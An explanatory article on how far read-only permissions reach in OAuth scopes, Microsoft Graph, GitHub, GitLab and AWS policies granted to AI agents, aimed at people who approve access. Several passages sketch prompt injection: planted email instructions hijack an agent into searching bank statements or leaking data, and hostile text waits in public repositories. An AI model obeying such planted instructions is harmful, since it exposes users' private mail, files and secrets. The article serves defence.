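# How much authority read permissions grant in OAuth scopes and cloud access policies

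## What a read permission is and what it leaves unsaid

A read permission lets a program look at stored information but not change it. Companies give such permissions to software agents, programs in which a language model decides which steps to take, so that the agents can answer questions about a mailbox, search code repositories or check the settings of a cloud account. These permissions can be granted through OAuth or cloud access policies. OAuth is a web standard that lets a person allow an application to use their account at another service, and it is used by mail, file-storage and code-hosting services. Cloud access policies are rules that an organisation renting computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google sets for who may do what with its machines and data.

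In both OAuth scopes and cloud access policies, "read-only" describes a kind of operation and does not by itself determine how much the holder may read. An agent that needs one invoice from a mailbox can hold the same permission as an agent that copies ten years of correspondence.

### How an agent gets read access through OAuth

Before OAuth, an application that needed a user's data typically asked for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, it gained far more access than it needed, and the user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also revoked every other application's access. OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string that represents a specific permission with a specific lifetime.

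Suppose a user wants an agent to summarise her mail. In OAuth's vocabulary she is the resource owner, the agent's application is the client, and the mail service is the resource server. A fourth party, the authorization server, signs users in and issues tokens. The mail company usually runs it. In the commonest arrangement the exchange goes like this:

1. The client sends the user's browser to the authorization server, together with its own identifier and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission that an application asks for and a user or administrator grants.
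2. The authorization server signs the user in and shows her a consent screen, where she accepts or refuses.
3. If she accepts, the server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code. Hardt recommends that the code live for ten minutes at most.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and, if the provider offers one, a refresh token.
5. The client attaches the access token to each request to the mail service, which checks it and returns the mail.

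The whole set of scopes, roles or policies that an agent holds for a piece of work is its grant. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" more narrowly, for a credential such as the code in step 3.)

The word "read" in a scope has no standard meaning. Each provider makes up its own scope names, and Jones and Hardt (2012) note in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* that no central registry of them exists and that they are meant for programs, not for display to users. The sentence on the consent screen is therefore the provider's own paraphrase, and an approver who wants to know what it covers has to look up the scope behind it. It is also useful to check what the provider granted, because Hardt's *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* allows the authorization server to ignore part or all of the requested scope, provided that it reports the actual scope whenever the two differ.

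Access tokens are usually short-lived. The one in the sample response in Hardt's specification expires after an hour. The short lifetime limits the damage from a leaked access token, but the client can exchange its refresh token for a new access token with the same or a narrower scope, without asking the user again. The agent can therefore keep its access for as long as the refresh token works, and an approval that a user clicked through in January may still produce new tokens in October.

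Most OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A mail service checks that the token is valid but not who is presenting it. Anyone who finds a copy in a log file can therefore use it, so Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in web addresses, which servers are very likely to log. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also point out that the server cannot distinguish one use of a token from any other use that the scope permits. If an attacker hijacks an agent while it is summarizing email and has it search for bank statements instead, the requests look ordinary to the server.

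All of this assumes that a user consents. OAuth also lets a client sign in with its own credentials if its access was arranged beforehand. Microsoft calls the first kind of access delegated permission, which lets an application act on behalf of a signed-in user, and the second application permission, which lets it act in its own name. Application permission often covers a whole organisation, so "read all mail" can mean one person's mailbox or everybody's.

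### How a cloud access policy works

Where OAuth starts from a user's consent, a cloud policy starts from an administrator's rule. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains its policies in terms of four elements: which principal can perform which actions on which resources, and under which conditions. The principal is the user or role that makes the request (a role is an identity that a person or a program can take on for a job). An action is a single named operation, a resource is the thing on which it works, and a condition is a further test, for instance of the date or the network address. Here are the four lines that do the work in a small policy, made up for illustration:

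```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Action": "s3:GetObject",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-invoices/2026/*",
"Condition": {"DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z"}}
```

S3 is Amazon's file storage, and a "bucket" is a container for files. The policy lets its holder fetch any file in the bucket acme-invoices whose name begins with "2026/", until the first of December. It doesn't name a principal because it is an identity-based policy. AWS's *Identity-based policies and resource-based policies* explains that an administrator attaches this kind of policy directly to a user, group or role. Anything that runs under that identity has the permission.

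The policy does not include the separate action for listing the bucket, so an agent with only this policy must already know the name of the file it wants. AWS denies every request by default, according to AWS's *Example IAM identity-based policies*, so the agent can do nothing else until somebody adds another rule. The condition in the fourth line is optional in AWS's policy grammar, and without it the policy would still be valid but have no end date.

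Cloud operations are divided into a control plane and a data plane. Control-plane operations manage resources, such as by creating a database, listing the databases in an account, or looking up a database's settings. Data-plane operations read or write what is stored inside those resources, such as the rows of a table. Both planes include read operations, and a policy can allow reads on one plane without allowing them on the other. Amazon's ready-made policies ReadOnlyAccess and ViewOnlyAccess differ mainly in which of these reads they allow.

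AWS sorts its actions into five access levels in policy summaries: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. AWS's *Understanding access levels in policy summaries* defines List as permission to see that an object exists but not what is in it, and Read as permission to read "the contents and attributes of resources". These levels are helpful as a start, but Read combines the text of a document with the attributes of a resource, so somebody who sees only "Read" in a summary cannot tell which of them the agent will get.

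### Five things that "read" leaves open

Sharma and colleagues divide an operation into an operator, such as "transfer", and its operands, such as "$100" and "to Bob". OAuth scopes control operators. "Read" is also an operator, and most of what an approver would like to know about a read permission lies in the operands or outside the request.

First, a read permission can leave unclear which objects it covers. The reach of a grant is the set of messages, files, repositories or records on which the permitted operations work. A scope for reading files might cover only the one file that a user picks, or every file that she can open, including those that colleagues have shared with her. The invoice policy above specifies its reach by naming a bucket and a prefix, but any file that someone later adds under "2026/" also falls within reach without a new approval.

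Read permissions also differ in which parts of an object they let the agent see. Content is what is stored in the object, such as the body of a message, the bytes of a file or the rows of a table. Metadata is data about the object, such as its name, sender, size, date or labels. Configuration is the settings of a service or resource. Some providers let an approver separate these. Gmail, for example, has a scope for message headers without the bodies. But metadata and configuration can be sensitive too. A list of who wrote to a company's lawyers, and when, can be very useful to its opponent in a legal dispute. Configuration may contain secrets, such as a database password that a developer has put in a program's settings.

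An ordinary mailbox-wide read scope covers every message in the mailbox, however old, including letters from people who had no reason to expect that a program would read them. Approvers may overlook this because they tend to think of an agent's work as starting when they grant access. Code repositories are worse in one respect because they also keep earlier versions of files, so a key that a programmer deleted from a file last year is normally still there in the history.

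How long a read permission lasts depends partly on the access token's one-hour lifetime, the refresh token's much longer lifetime, and the end date, if any, in a cloud policy. These limits affect only future access and don't remove data the agent has already copied.

A read scope does not limit what the holder can do with what it learns. One such limit would be confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. A read scope provides no confinement because it governs only requests to the mail service. Once the message has arrived, the agent can quote it in a report, send it to another tool or leave it in a log. If the message contains a link for resetting a password, reading it also gives the agent most of what it needs to take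 over an account.

Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes cannot close these gaps, at least for agents, because operands come in too many combinations, amounts vary continuously, and some values are unknown until the task is under way, as in "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". They simulated hostile calls that kept the permitted operator but changed the amount or the recipient, and authorization by scope allowed all of them. This is a fair demonstration, though the result follows almost by construction, since a scope for transfers contains no amount to check.

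For reading, the argument seems too strong to me if it means that narrower permissions are not worth having. A folder, sender or date range is often known in advance, and a provider can build it into a permission, much as the invoice policy does with its prefix. The argument does apply to a task like "find the contract that the latest email refers to", where nobody can name the target until the agent has opened the email.

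### Footprint and reach

One part of a grant's size has an exact definition. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, starts from the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish the operations that each scope opens up. Write *M(s)* for the set of operations that scope *s* authorises, and *F* for a grant, taken as a set of scopes. The footprint of the grant is then the union of those sets:

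$$A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s)$$

The footprint is the set of operations that at least one of the scopes allows. Suppose a mail scope authorises three operations (list messages, get a message, get an attachment) and a calendar scope authorises two (list events, get an event). Together they have a footprint of five. Adding a third scope that authorises only listing messages leaves the footprint at five, because the mail scope already allows that operation. The number of scopes on a consent screen is therefore a poor measure of how much they allow.

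Google's scope cloud-platform.read-only authorises 565 methods across 27 services in Xu's data. Xu counts 61 of those methods as changing state, despite the scope's name. The count is based on the type of web request each method uses, with an allowance for methods that only look like writes, so some of the 61 may be harmless. Still, it is a reason to check a scope's list of operations before assuming that "read-only" rules out changes.

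The formula omits the number of objects an agent can reach. An agent with a read scope on a mailbox of forty messages has the same footprint as one with that scope on a mailbox of four hundred thousand. Xu acknowledges that tables of methods omit conditions and limits on particular resources. The bucket name, prefix and end date in the invoice policy therefore do not change its footprint, even though they are most of what makes the policy careful.

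A policy can have a wide footprint and a narrow reach, or the reverse. An example in AWS's *How permissions and policies provide access management* allows every action of DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, on a single table called Books, so its footprint is wide but its reach is one table. A policy that allowed only s3:GetObject, on every bucket in the account, would have a footprint of one operation but might reach every file the company stores there. For somebody worried about leaks, the second policy is very likely more dangerous, though comparing footprints alone would make it look tiny.

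### Least privilege, and what a read-only limit protects

The standard advice on how much to grant also comes from Saltzer and Schroeder. Their principle of least privilege is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate if somebody misuses a privilege.

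Least privilege applies to reading as well as writing, so read-only access does not always satisfy it, though people often treat the two as the same. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples is the military rule of "need to know", which is entirely about who may see what. An agent that needs last month's invoices but can read the whole mailbox has more privilege than its job requires, even though it cannot change anything.

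The confusion comes from treating integrity and confidentiality as the same protection. Integrity means that nobody alters information without authority, and confidentiality means that nobody sees it without authority. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorised modification and unauthorised release as separate violations, and note that an intruder can alter information without seeing it. A thief can also copy a file without changing it.

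A read-only limit mainly protects integrity. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in an email and the agent follows them (prompt injection). If the agent's whole grant is read-only, it cannot use that grant to delete the mailbox or send messages from it. It can still collect any data the grant covers, and if it has another way to send data out, such as a web-browsing tool, the limit on writing to the mailbox won't prevent a leak. Confidentiality depends on which objects the agent can read, which parts of them, and from what period. The protection of integrity is also incomplete, because the data an agent can read sometimes includes passwords and keys, and anyone who reads a key with write access can then write.

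## Assessing a read scope for mail and files

Google and Microsoft each offer several scopes for reading mail and files. The scopes differ in which objects they cover, which parts of an object they return and whether the agent can search. Their names don't reliably indicate these differences. For example, one of the narrowest Google Drive scopes doesn't have "read" in its name and permits deletion.

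### The Gmail read scopes

Read-only access to Gmail usually means the scope gmail.readonly, which Google describes as "View your email messages and settings". It lets an application read every message in the mailbox in full, including attachments. The application can also request spam and trash, so it can probably still read a message the user deleted yesterday. Approvers may overlook the word "settings", which covers things like the user's mail filters.

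An application with gmail.readonly can also search messages. Google's *Searching for Messages* explains that a query can filter them by sender, date, label and other properties, using much the same syntax as the search box on the Gmail website.

The scope gmail.metadata covers the same messages but returns only their labels and headers, not the body or any attachments. Headers are the lines at the top of a message that record its sender, recipients, date, subject and the servers it passed through. *Method*, Google's reference page for listing messages, rules out search queries under gmail.metadata, though an application can still filter by label.

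Google's servers enforce both limits. Disrupt (2021), in *GetMessage issue using gmail api*, reports that a request for a full message returned the error "Metadata scope doesn't allow format FULL", and andreiacristina.couto, in *GSuite / Get Emails*, got a similar refusal for a search. Google's reference page doesn't explain the ban on searching. A likely reason is that Gmail's search looks inside the text of messages. An application that could search for "chemotherapy" and count the hits would learn something about the message bodies without opening them.

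Google also has scopes for Gmail add-ons, small applications that run in a panel beside the open message. The scope gmail.addons.current.message.readonly lets an add-on read that message while the add-on is running. A similar scope ending in "metadata" gives access only to the message's metadata, and one ending in "action" lets the add-on read the message when the user interacts with the add-on. An add-on with only these scopes cannot list or search the mailbox, because the listing method accepts none of them, so the user has to find and open each message before the add-on can read it.

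Google's short description of the first add-on scope, "View your email messages when the add-on is running", sounds almost as broad as the description of gmail.readonly. Only the scope's name shows that it is limited to the current message, so a cautious user who relies on the description might needlessly refuse the narrower permission.

An agent that connects to mail through IMAP, the older protocol that desktop mail programs use, needs much more than read permission, even if it only ever reads. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts all use of IMAP under the scope https://mail.google.com/, which also lets its holder send mail and permanently delete the whole mailbox. Microsoft's IMAP permission also covers reading and writing.

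### What "restricted" means at Google

Google sorts its scopes into three tiers by how closely it checks the developer. Non-sensitive scopes need only basic verification of the application. Sensitive scopes, which give access to specific user data, need an additional check. Restricted scopes give what Google calls "wide access to Google user data", and an application that requests one must pass a separate verification under stricter data rules. An application that stores this data on servers or transmits it must also go through a security assessment.

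According to a Google verification email included in *Private message regarding*, an outside assessor carries out the assessment under a programme called CASA, and the developer has to renew it every year. In the email, this requirement covers every application with restricted access, but in Google's documentation it applies only when data is on servers or in transit. The difference hardly matters for most agents, because they have to send the mail to a language model on somebody's servers anyway.

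Google puts both gmail.readonly and gmail.metadata in its restricted tier. Its scope list gives no separate reason for including gmail.metadata, but the tier is defined by breadth of access, and gmail.metadata covers every message in the mailbox. The add-on scope that returns the full text of one open message is only in the sensitive tier. Google therefore seems, reasonably, to treat the headers of a whole mailbox as a bigger disclosure than the text of one message.

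The gmail.send scope, which lets an application send mail in the user's name, is also only in the sensitive tier. Google therefore demands more from an application that reads headers than from one that sends messages, which conflicts with the assumption that read access is always safer.

A passed review gives an approver evidence that somebody examined the vendor's security and its reasons for requesting access, but it doesn't reduce what the permission allows. A token stolen from a reviewed application gives the same access to a mailbox as one stolen from an unreviewed application. The review also covers the application's features in general, so it can't establish whether a particular customer's task needs them.

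### An invented example: twelve invoices in a mailbox of 40,000 messages

Suppose a bookkeeper has 40,000 messages in her Gmail account and wants an agent to collect the 12 invoices that one supplier sent her this year. The mailbox, the supplier and the numbers are all invented. The task needs

$$\frac{12}{40{,}000} = 0.0003 = 0.03\%$$

of the messages. The table gives what each scope would expose and whether the agent could finish the job.

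| Scope | Messages within reach | What the agent can see of them | Can it search? | Can it collect the invoices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | 40,000 | Everything, plus the mailbox settings | Yes | Yes |
| gmail.metadata | 40,000 | Headers and labels | No, it can only filter by label | No, it cannot open them |
| gmail.addons.current.message.readonly | The open one, so 12 over the whole job | Everything | No | Yes, if she finds and opens each invoice |

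With gmail.readonly, the agent can search for messages from the supplier's billing address that arrived this year and have an attachment. The search might return 15 messages, and the agent would open only those. This is careful, but the agent chooses the query each time and the scope does not restrict it. The agent can still read the other 39,988 messages, and so can an attacker who hijacks it partway through the task.

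With gmail.metadata the agent cannot search, so it has to go through the whole mailbox. Google returns at most 500 messages per list request, and each entry contains only two identifiers. The agent therefore needs 80 requests to list all 40,000 messages, and then has to fetch the headers of each one individually. It can then make a good guess at which 12 messages are the invoices, but it cannot open them. Although gmail.metadata is the narrower permission, the agent has handled far more of her mail than a careful agent with gmail.readonly would have.

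If she had already put the invoices under their own label, the agent could list exactly those 12 in one request, though it still couldn't open them. The scope would be enough for a smaller task, such as checking when the supplier sent each invoice.

The add-on scope exposes only the 12 messages, but the bookkeeper has to find them herself. This is manageable for 12 invoices, though it would be impractical for 1,200.

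None of the scopes matches the task, because Gmail has no scope limited to messages from one supplier or under one label. An approver who can use only these scopes must either grant access to the whole mailbox or have a person select every message.

### What headers and subject lines disclose

The gmail.metadata scope exposes sensitive information even though it leaves out message bodies. The senders' addresses alone show where the user banks, which clinic she attends, which union or church writes to her, and whether a recruiter has been in touch. Subject lines often reveal the substance of a message, as with "Your biopsy results are ready" or "Re: settlement offer, second draft".

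A scope that exposes only the headers of 40,000 messages can reveal a good deal about a person's life, perhaps more than the full text of a few dozen messages would. Email Meter, a company whose product measures how staff use email, says its systems never read or store message bodies. It can still work out who sent what, which message answers which, and how long people take to reply. An employer could use the same information to see which employees ignore their manager and who has started writing to a competitor.

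Some services also put sign-in codes in the subject line, so even this scope can occasionally help an attacker get into another account. An attacker with gmail.readonly can also read password-reset links.

File names can also reveal sensitive information. Without opening either document, someone who sees "Redundancies 2027 DRAFT v3" and "Site closure, legal advice" in a folder can infer that the organisation is probably considering redundancies and a site closure.

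### Google Drive and its file picker

Google Drive has two scopes similar to the Gmail pair. Google's *DriveScopes* describes drive.readonly as "See and download all your Google Drive files" and drive.metadata.readonly as "See information about your Google Drive files". An agent with drive.metadata.readonly can list files and look them up by name but cannot read their contents. Google classes both scopes as restricted.

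The interesting one is drive.file. It lets an application see, edit, create and delete files, but "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app". Those are the files that the application itself creates and the ones that the user hands to it, usually through the Google Picker, a file-selection window that Google supplies. The exchange is simple:

1. The application opens the picker, and the user sees her own files there.
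2. She selects one or more of them. The developer can limit the window to certain types, such as spreadsheets.
3. The application gains access as soon as she clicks "Select", as Koleda (2019), in *drive.file scope*, confirmed to a developer who wondered whether a further step was necessary.
4. The application reads the files with its ordinary token. It can list only the files that it created or received in this way.

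With this arrangement, the user gives the agent permission to read a file by choosing it. This works for a request like "summarise these three contracts", but not for "find the contract that mentions the Hamburg warehouse", because the agent cannot search files the user has not chosen.

Access through drive.file also lasts beyond the day the user picks the files. Google explains how an application can return to them later, so the number of files it can access grows with use. A user who picks five files a week will have granted access to 260 after a year, and will probably have forgotten most of them.

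Neither drive.file nor drive.readonly is narrower in every respect. An attacker who hijacks an agent with drive.file can delete or alter the picked files, which drive.readonly would prevent, but cannot read any others. An organisation that allows agents only read-only scopes would have to choose drive.readonly and expose the whole Drive. If leaks are its main worry, that is the wrong choice, because it can keep backups of the picked files but cannot take back a leaked document.

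Google pushes developers to use drive.file. The scope is non-sensitive, so it needs neither Google's approval nor the yearly assessment. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers not to request broad Drive access if their users only upload, download or delete specific files, and Google wants evidence before it makes an exception.

This is a problem for programs designed to handle a whole Drive. In *Google Drive builtin app verification*, a discussion about the synchronisation program rclone, one participant gathered that the Drive team did not consider access to existing files a sufficient reason for the full scope. Participants then discussed how users of such a program would pick files at all. Command-line agents have the same problem unless their developers build a web page for the picker.

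### Mail permissions in Microsoft Graph

Applications access mail, files and other data in Microsoft 365 through Microsoft Graph. Its counterpart to gmail.readonly is Mail.Read, which returns whole messages. Mail.ReadBasic returns messages without the body, body preview, attachments or extended properties, which are additional fields stored with a message.

Microsoft's *New basic read access to a users mailbox* (2019) says the company added Mail.ReadBasic because of "huge demand" from customers and partners. Its example is a service that receives a notification whenever mail arrives and then looks up basic details such as the sender and the time. Before Mail.ReadBasic, such a service had to request access to message bodies as well.

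Some services, such as Email Meter, still request Mail.Read because Mail.ReadBasic leaves out fields they need. Email Meter uses the extended properties to tell whether a message was sent or received and which earlier message it answers. The company promises not to access message bodies and says it will switch when Microsoft introduces a suitable narrower permission. Until then, customers have only its word, because Mail.Read would let its software read everything. An approver who gets a similar request should ask which missing field makes the narrower permission unusable. A vendor that can't name one may not have tried the narrower permission.

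### Delegated and application permissions

The same permission name can cover very different amounts of data. Microsoft lists most of its permissions in both a delegated and an application form. The five read permissions that matter most for mail and files grant the following access.

| Permission | Reach as a delegated permission | Reach as an application permission |
|---|---|---|
| Mail.ReadBasic | The signed-in user's mailbox, without bodies or attachments | All mailboxes in the organisation, without bodies or attachments |
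| Mail.Read | The signed-in user's mailbox | All mailboxes in the organisation |
| Files.Read.All | Every file that the user can open | Every file in every site collection |
| Sites.Read.All | Documents and list items in all site collections, on the user's behalf | Documents and list items in all site collections |
| Sites.Selected | Sites that an administrator names, on the user's behalf | Sites that an administrator names |

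If the bookkeeper used Outlook instead of Gmail at a company with 500 employees, all with mailboxes as full as hers, Mail.Read would give access to her 40,000 messages as a delegated permission and to 20 million messages as an application permission. The 20 million would include the mail of the managing director and the personnel department, although the task would still require only the same 12 invoices.

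Microsoft requires an administrator to approve the application form of all five permissions. The delegated forms need an administrator's approval only if the organisation's consent policy requires it. Since 2025, Microsoft's default policy has required it before a third-party application gets delegated access to users' files and sites. A single approval of delegated Files.Read.All lets an agent read every file the employee can open, which may be a large part of the company's documents if people share folders freely. The narrower Files.Read covers only her own files on a work account, but on a personal account it also covers files that others have shared with her.

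The wording on the screen doesn't always show how much access a permission grants. Sites.Read.All is displayed as "Read items in all site collections" whether it is a delegated or an application permission, but the delegated form covers only items the user could already see, while the application form covers all of them. An administrator therefore has to check the permission's type as well as its description.

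Delegated access can also be broad. It depends on the user's own rights, so a grant from one finance director may expose more than grants from fifty junior employees. An application that also requests offline_access receives a refresh token, and Microsoft says that it can then work with the user's data "even when users are not currently using the app".

### Selected sites and selected files

Sites.Selected is a narrower alternative to Sites.Read.All. SharePoint is Microsoft's system for shared documents, and a site collection is a group of its sites that an organisation manages together. After Sites.Selected is approved, an administrator must specify in SharePoint which site collections the application may use and what it may do there. An agent that answers questions about the travel policy can therefore be limited to the personnel handbook's site.

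The name Sites.Selected doesn't show whether an agent can write. The administrator sets that for each site in SharePoint, so an auditor who finds Sites.Selected in a list of permissions has to check the SharePoint settings to see what access the agent has. Microsoft also has similar permissions for single lists, list items and files, for cases where access to a whole site is too much.

Microsoft's Files.Read.Selected permission looks like a read-only version of drive.file. It covers files that the user selects, and access ends after several hours, so it doesn't slowly accumulate as it does with Google's scope. But Microsoft offers the permission only for file handlers, extensions that open particular types of file in Office 365, and says that applications should not use it to call Graph directly. Since an ordinary agent can't use it, the agent's developer can request a broader permission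 such as Files.Read, which covers all of the user's own files, or ask an administrator to grant access to particular sites or files.

Some permissions grant access to files and conversations without mentioning either in their names. In its delegated form, Group.Read.All allows an application to list groups and their members, and also to read the calendars, conversations and files of every group that the user can access. A reviewer who checks only the permissions that start with "Mail", "Files" or "Sites" would miss it.

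### Confining an application to named mailboxes

An agent that runs without a signed-in user, for example to process invoices at night, needs an application permission. The ordinary Mail.Read would let it read everyone's mail in the organization. Microsoft's Exchange team admitted in *Announcing Public Preview of Role Based Access Control for Applications* (2022) that this "leads to over-privileged applications". The feature the team announced there, which Microsoft fully released in 2023, lets an administrator limit the permission to chosen mailboxes.

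Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* sets out the procedure, which for an invoice agent would go roughly like this:

1. The administrator registers the application with Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, by creating a pointer to its identity in Entra, the directory in which Microsoft keeps users and applications.
2. She defines a management scope, a rule that picks out mailboxes by their properties. Here it would match only the accounts department's shared mailbox.
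3. She assigns the role "Application Mail.Read" to the application for that scope. If headers are enough, she can assign "Application Mail.ReadBasic" instead and limit both the mailboxes and the parts of each message.
4. She removes any organisation-wide Mail.Read that the application already holds in Entra.
5. She tests the result with a command that reports whether a given mailbox is in scope.

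The fourth step is easy to forget, and without it the other steps do nothing. Exchange and Entra each grant access independently, and the application gets whatever either of them allows. If $R_E$ is the set of mailboxes open to it through Entra and $R_X$ the set open through Exchange, then its reach is

$$R = R_E \cup R_X$$

If $R_E$ contains every mailbox in the organisation, so does $R$, however carefully the administrator defines $R_X$. Footprints combine in the same way, so a narrow scope granted alongside a wide one changes nothing.

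The test in the fifth step will not catch the mistake, because the command ignores permissions granted in Entra. It can list the managing director's mailbox as out of scope while the agent is reading it. An auditor should check the application's permissions in Entra separately, or have the agent request a message from a forbidden mailbox and see whether the request fails. Changes can take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach a running application, so she should allow for that delay before trusting the result of the request.

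An older mechanism, Application Access Policies, does limit permissions granted in Entra. Microsoft's list of Graph permissions still mentions it next to Mail.Read, but Microsoft's *Limiting application permissions to specific Exchange Online mailboxes using Application Access Policies* calls it a legacy feature and tells administrators not to use it for new configurations. An existing policy may be working well, but its owner should plan to replace it.

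### Which scopes connectors request

A connector is the component that links an agent or another product to a mailbox or file store. Its vendor has usually picked the scope before an approver reviews it, and that scope may be wider than the job requires.

*How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?* is a discussion among users of n8n, a tool for building automated workflows that can include agents. One user had set up a Google project with read-only scopes, but could sign in only by granting full permission. Another explained that n8n's built-in Gmail credential also requests gmail.modify and gmail.compose. The solution was to create a custom credential and list the read scope there. These details come from the users, and n8n may have changed the credential since.

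Other vendors request a broad scope and promise to use little of it. Merge, a platform that connects software products to their customers' file storage, requests drive.readonly. Merge's *What scopes are required for file storage integrations?* explains that with "selective sync" on, Merge processes only the files and folders that the user chooses. The user chooses them in a picker, much as with drive.file, but Merge needs the broad scope to list the user's files there, and its token can still read all of them afterwards. Merge enforces this selection itself, whereas Google enforces it under drive.file, so the selection gives no protection if somebody steals the token from Merge.

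Paragon, which sells a similar platform, also lists drive.readonly but tells developers they can request drive.file with Google's picker if they need only user-selected files. LangChain, a framework for building agents, uses drive.file by default to load documents from Drive. Affinity, which makes software for managing business contacts, offers a mail connection that uses Mail.ReadBasic. Commercial products can therefore use the narrower scopes, and a vendor who says this is impossible is mistaken.

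The AI company Unique uses only delegated permissions for its Outlook connector. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* states that each permission is the minimum for its function and that "no narrower alternative exists". This may well be right, since Microsoft lists no delegated permission for a single mail folder or sender. But the minimum depends on which function the vendor chooses to offer. A connector that searches all of a user's mail needs permission to read all of it, even if a customer wants the connector only for invoices.

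These are mostly specialist products, so their choices are a poor guide to what the best-known assistants request. The approver can usually check any assistant's request directly, because the consent page's web address normally lists the scopes after "scope=". This list is better evidence than the vendor's help pages, which may describe an earlier version of the connector.

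## Assessing a read token for code repositories

Developers connect agents to code much as they connect them to mail. A repository stores a project's files and their earlier versions, and GitHub is the largest service that hosts repositories. GitHub issues several kinds of token, and the oldest kind cannot grant read access to private code without also granting write access.

### Classic tokens and the repo scope

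A personal access token is a string that a user creates in her GitHub settings and gives to a program in place of a password. The older type, which GitHub calls "classic", uses OAuth scopes. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the `repo` scope grants both read and write access to private code. It also covers collaborators, webhooks (automatic notifications to other servers) and an organisation's team memberships. A classic token with no scopes can read public repositories, but no scope grants read-only access to private code.

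GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* states that "you can't scope source code access to read-only". Classic personal access tokens use the same scopes. If a vendor says that its agent has read-only access to private code through either kind of token, an approver should ask what enforces the limit, because the token doesn't.

A classic token also covers every repository that its owner can open, including her personal ones and those of every organisation she belongs to, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. An OAuth application with the repo scope gets the same user-wide access. Organisations can restrict which applications their members connect, but without such restrictions, one developer's consent is enough to give an application access.

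A company can work around this by creating a separate GitHub account with read-only access to one repository and making a classic token for that account, because a token never grants more rights than its owner has. The agent can't change the company's code with this token. It can still create a public repository under the new account and copy the code there, so the arrangement protects the code's integrity much better than its confidentiality.

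### Fine-grained tokens

GitHub introduced fine-grained personal access tokens in 2022. The user chooses one owner (herself or a single organisation), all or some of that owner's repositories, and a separate level of access for each kind of data. The Contents permission covers the code, and Issues covers bug reports and similar discussions. Metadata covers basic facts such as a repository's name and description, and GitHub adds it automatically to a token that can read contents. A token can therefore let an agent read the bug reports in one repository but not its code.

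Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub. This reveals nothing secret, but strangers can write in many of those repositories, so an agent whose token covers a single private repository may still read hostile instructions in a public one.

GitHub continues to split its permissions into narrower ones. Programs that needed only data about build artifacts, the files an automated build produces, used to require access to a repository's contents. GitHub's *New fine-grained permission for artifact metadata is now generally available* (2026) announced a separate permission for that data and told developers to switch by 3 February 2026. A token issued before the change may still have access to all the code, even though its job no longer requires it.

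A fine-grained token can't yet cover two organisations at once, and contractors added as outside collaborators can still reach an organisation's repositories only with a classic token. Organisation owners can block classic tokens and require their own approval for fine-grained ones. Blocking classic tokens is probably the most useful setting for a company that wants its agents to be read-only, though it then has to give those contractors another way to reach its repositories.

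### GitHub App installation tokens

A GitHub App has its own identity and doesn't need an employee's. An organisation owner installs it on all repositories or on selected ones, and the app then requests installation tokens, which expire after an hour. Fine-grained tokens offer the same permissions and the same choice of repositories as GitHub Apps do (GitHub, 2022).

GitHub recommends GitHub Apps over personal tokens for long-lived integrations and for access on an organisation's behalf. A personal token stops working when its owner loses access, so a nightly job that uses one can fail after the owner resigns.

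An approver should check which repositories the app's installation covers, as well as which ones the token covers. An app can request a token for only some of the installation's repositories, but anyone who steals the app's private key can request one for all of them. If the owner chose "all repositories", the installation also covers any that the organisation creates later.

### GitLab's read scopes

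GitLab does have read-only scopes for private code. The read_repository scope lets a program download a project's code and history. The read_api scope is much broader, though its name may sound narrower. It lets a program read almost anything the user can see through GitLab's API, including code, issues and build logs. If the user maintains a project, this probably includes passwords in the project's build variables, since the API returns the values of most variables to maintainers.

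On an ordinary personal token, both scopes apply to every project the user can open. GitLab now also has fine-grained tokens. According to GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations*, a token for a group also works on the projects in that group, so an agent that needs one project should get a token for that project alone.

### Issues, build logs and stored secrets

Much of the sensitive information around a repository is outside its files. GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for building and testing code automatically, keeps a log of each run and stores the passwords and keys that builds use. Fine-grained tokens and GitHub Apps have separate permissions for these.

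| Permission (read level) | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| Contents | Files and their history |
| Issues | Bug reports and the comments on them |
| Actions | Build runs, their logs and artifacts |
| Secrets | The names of stored Actions secrets, but not their values |
| Variables | The names and values of build variables |
| Secret scanning alerts | Reports of secrets that GitHub has found in the repository |

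The names in the table are a poor guide to the danger. Read access to secret scanning alerts is more dangerous than the Secrets permission, although Secrets sounds like the worst one to grant. An alert normally includes the leaked secret itself. With the Secrets permission, an agent learns only that a secret called, say, PROD_DB_PASSWORD exists, because GitHub never returns the stored values.

GitHub blanks out stored secrets in build logs, but only where the exact value appears. If a program prints an encoded version of a password, or a password that nobody saved as a GitHub secret, anyone with the Actions permission can read it in the log.

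With a classic token, the repo scope covers the files, issues and logs, so a user can't grant access to one without the others.

### What a repository's history contains

Read access to a repository's contents covers its whole history, including deleted files. Git, the program that GitHub and GitLab are built around, records each saved change as a commit. Deleting a file adds a new commit without it, but the earlier commits still contain it.

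An agent can recover a deleted file with ordinary read operations. GitHub's official server for agents has one tool that lists the commits that changed a given path and another that returns the full text each commit added or removed. The agent can also read unfinished branches and the code in pull requests (proposed changes) that the team never accepted. If it downloads the repository with `git clone`, it gets the history by default and can search it offline.

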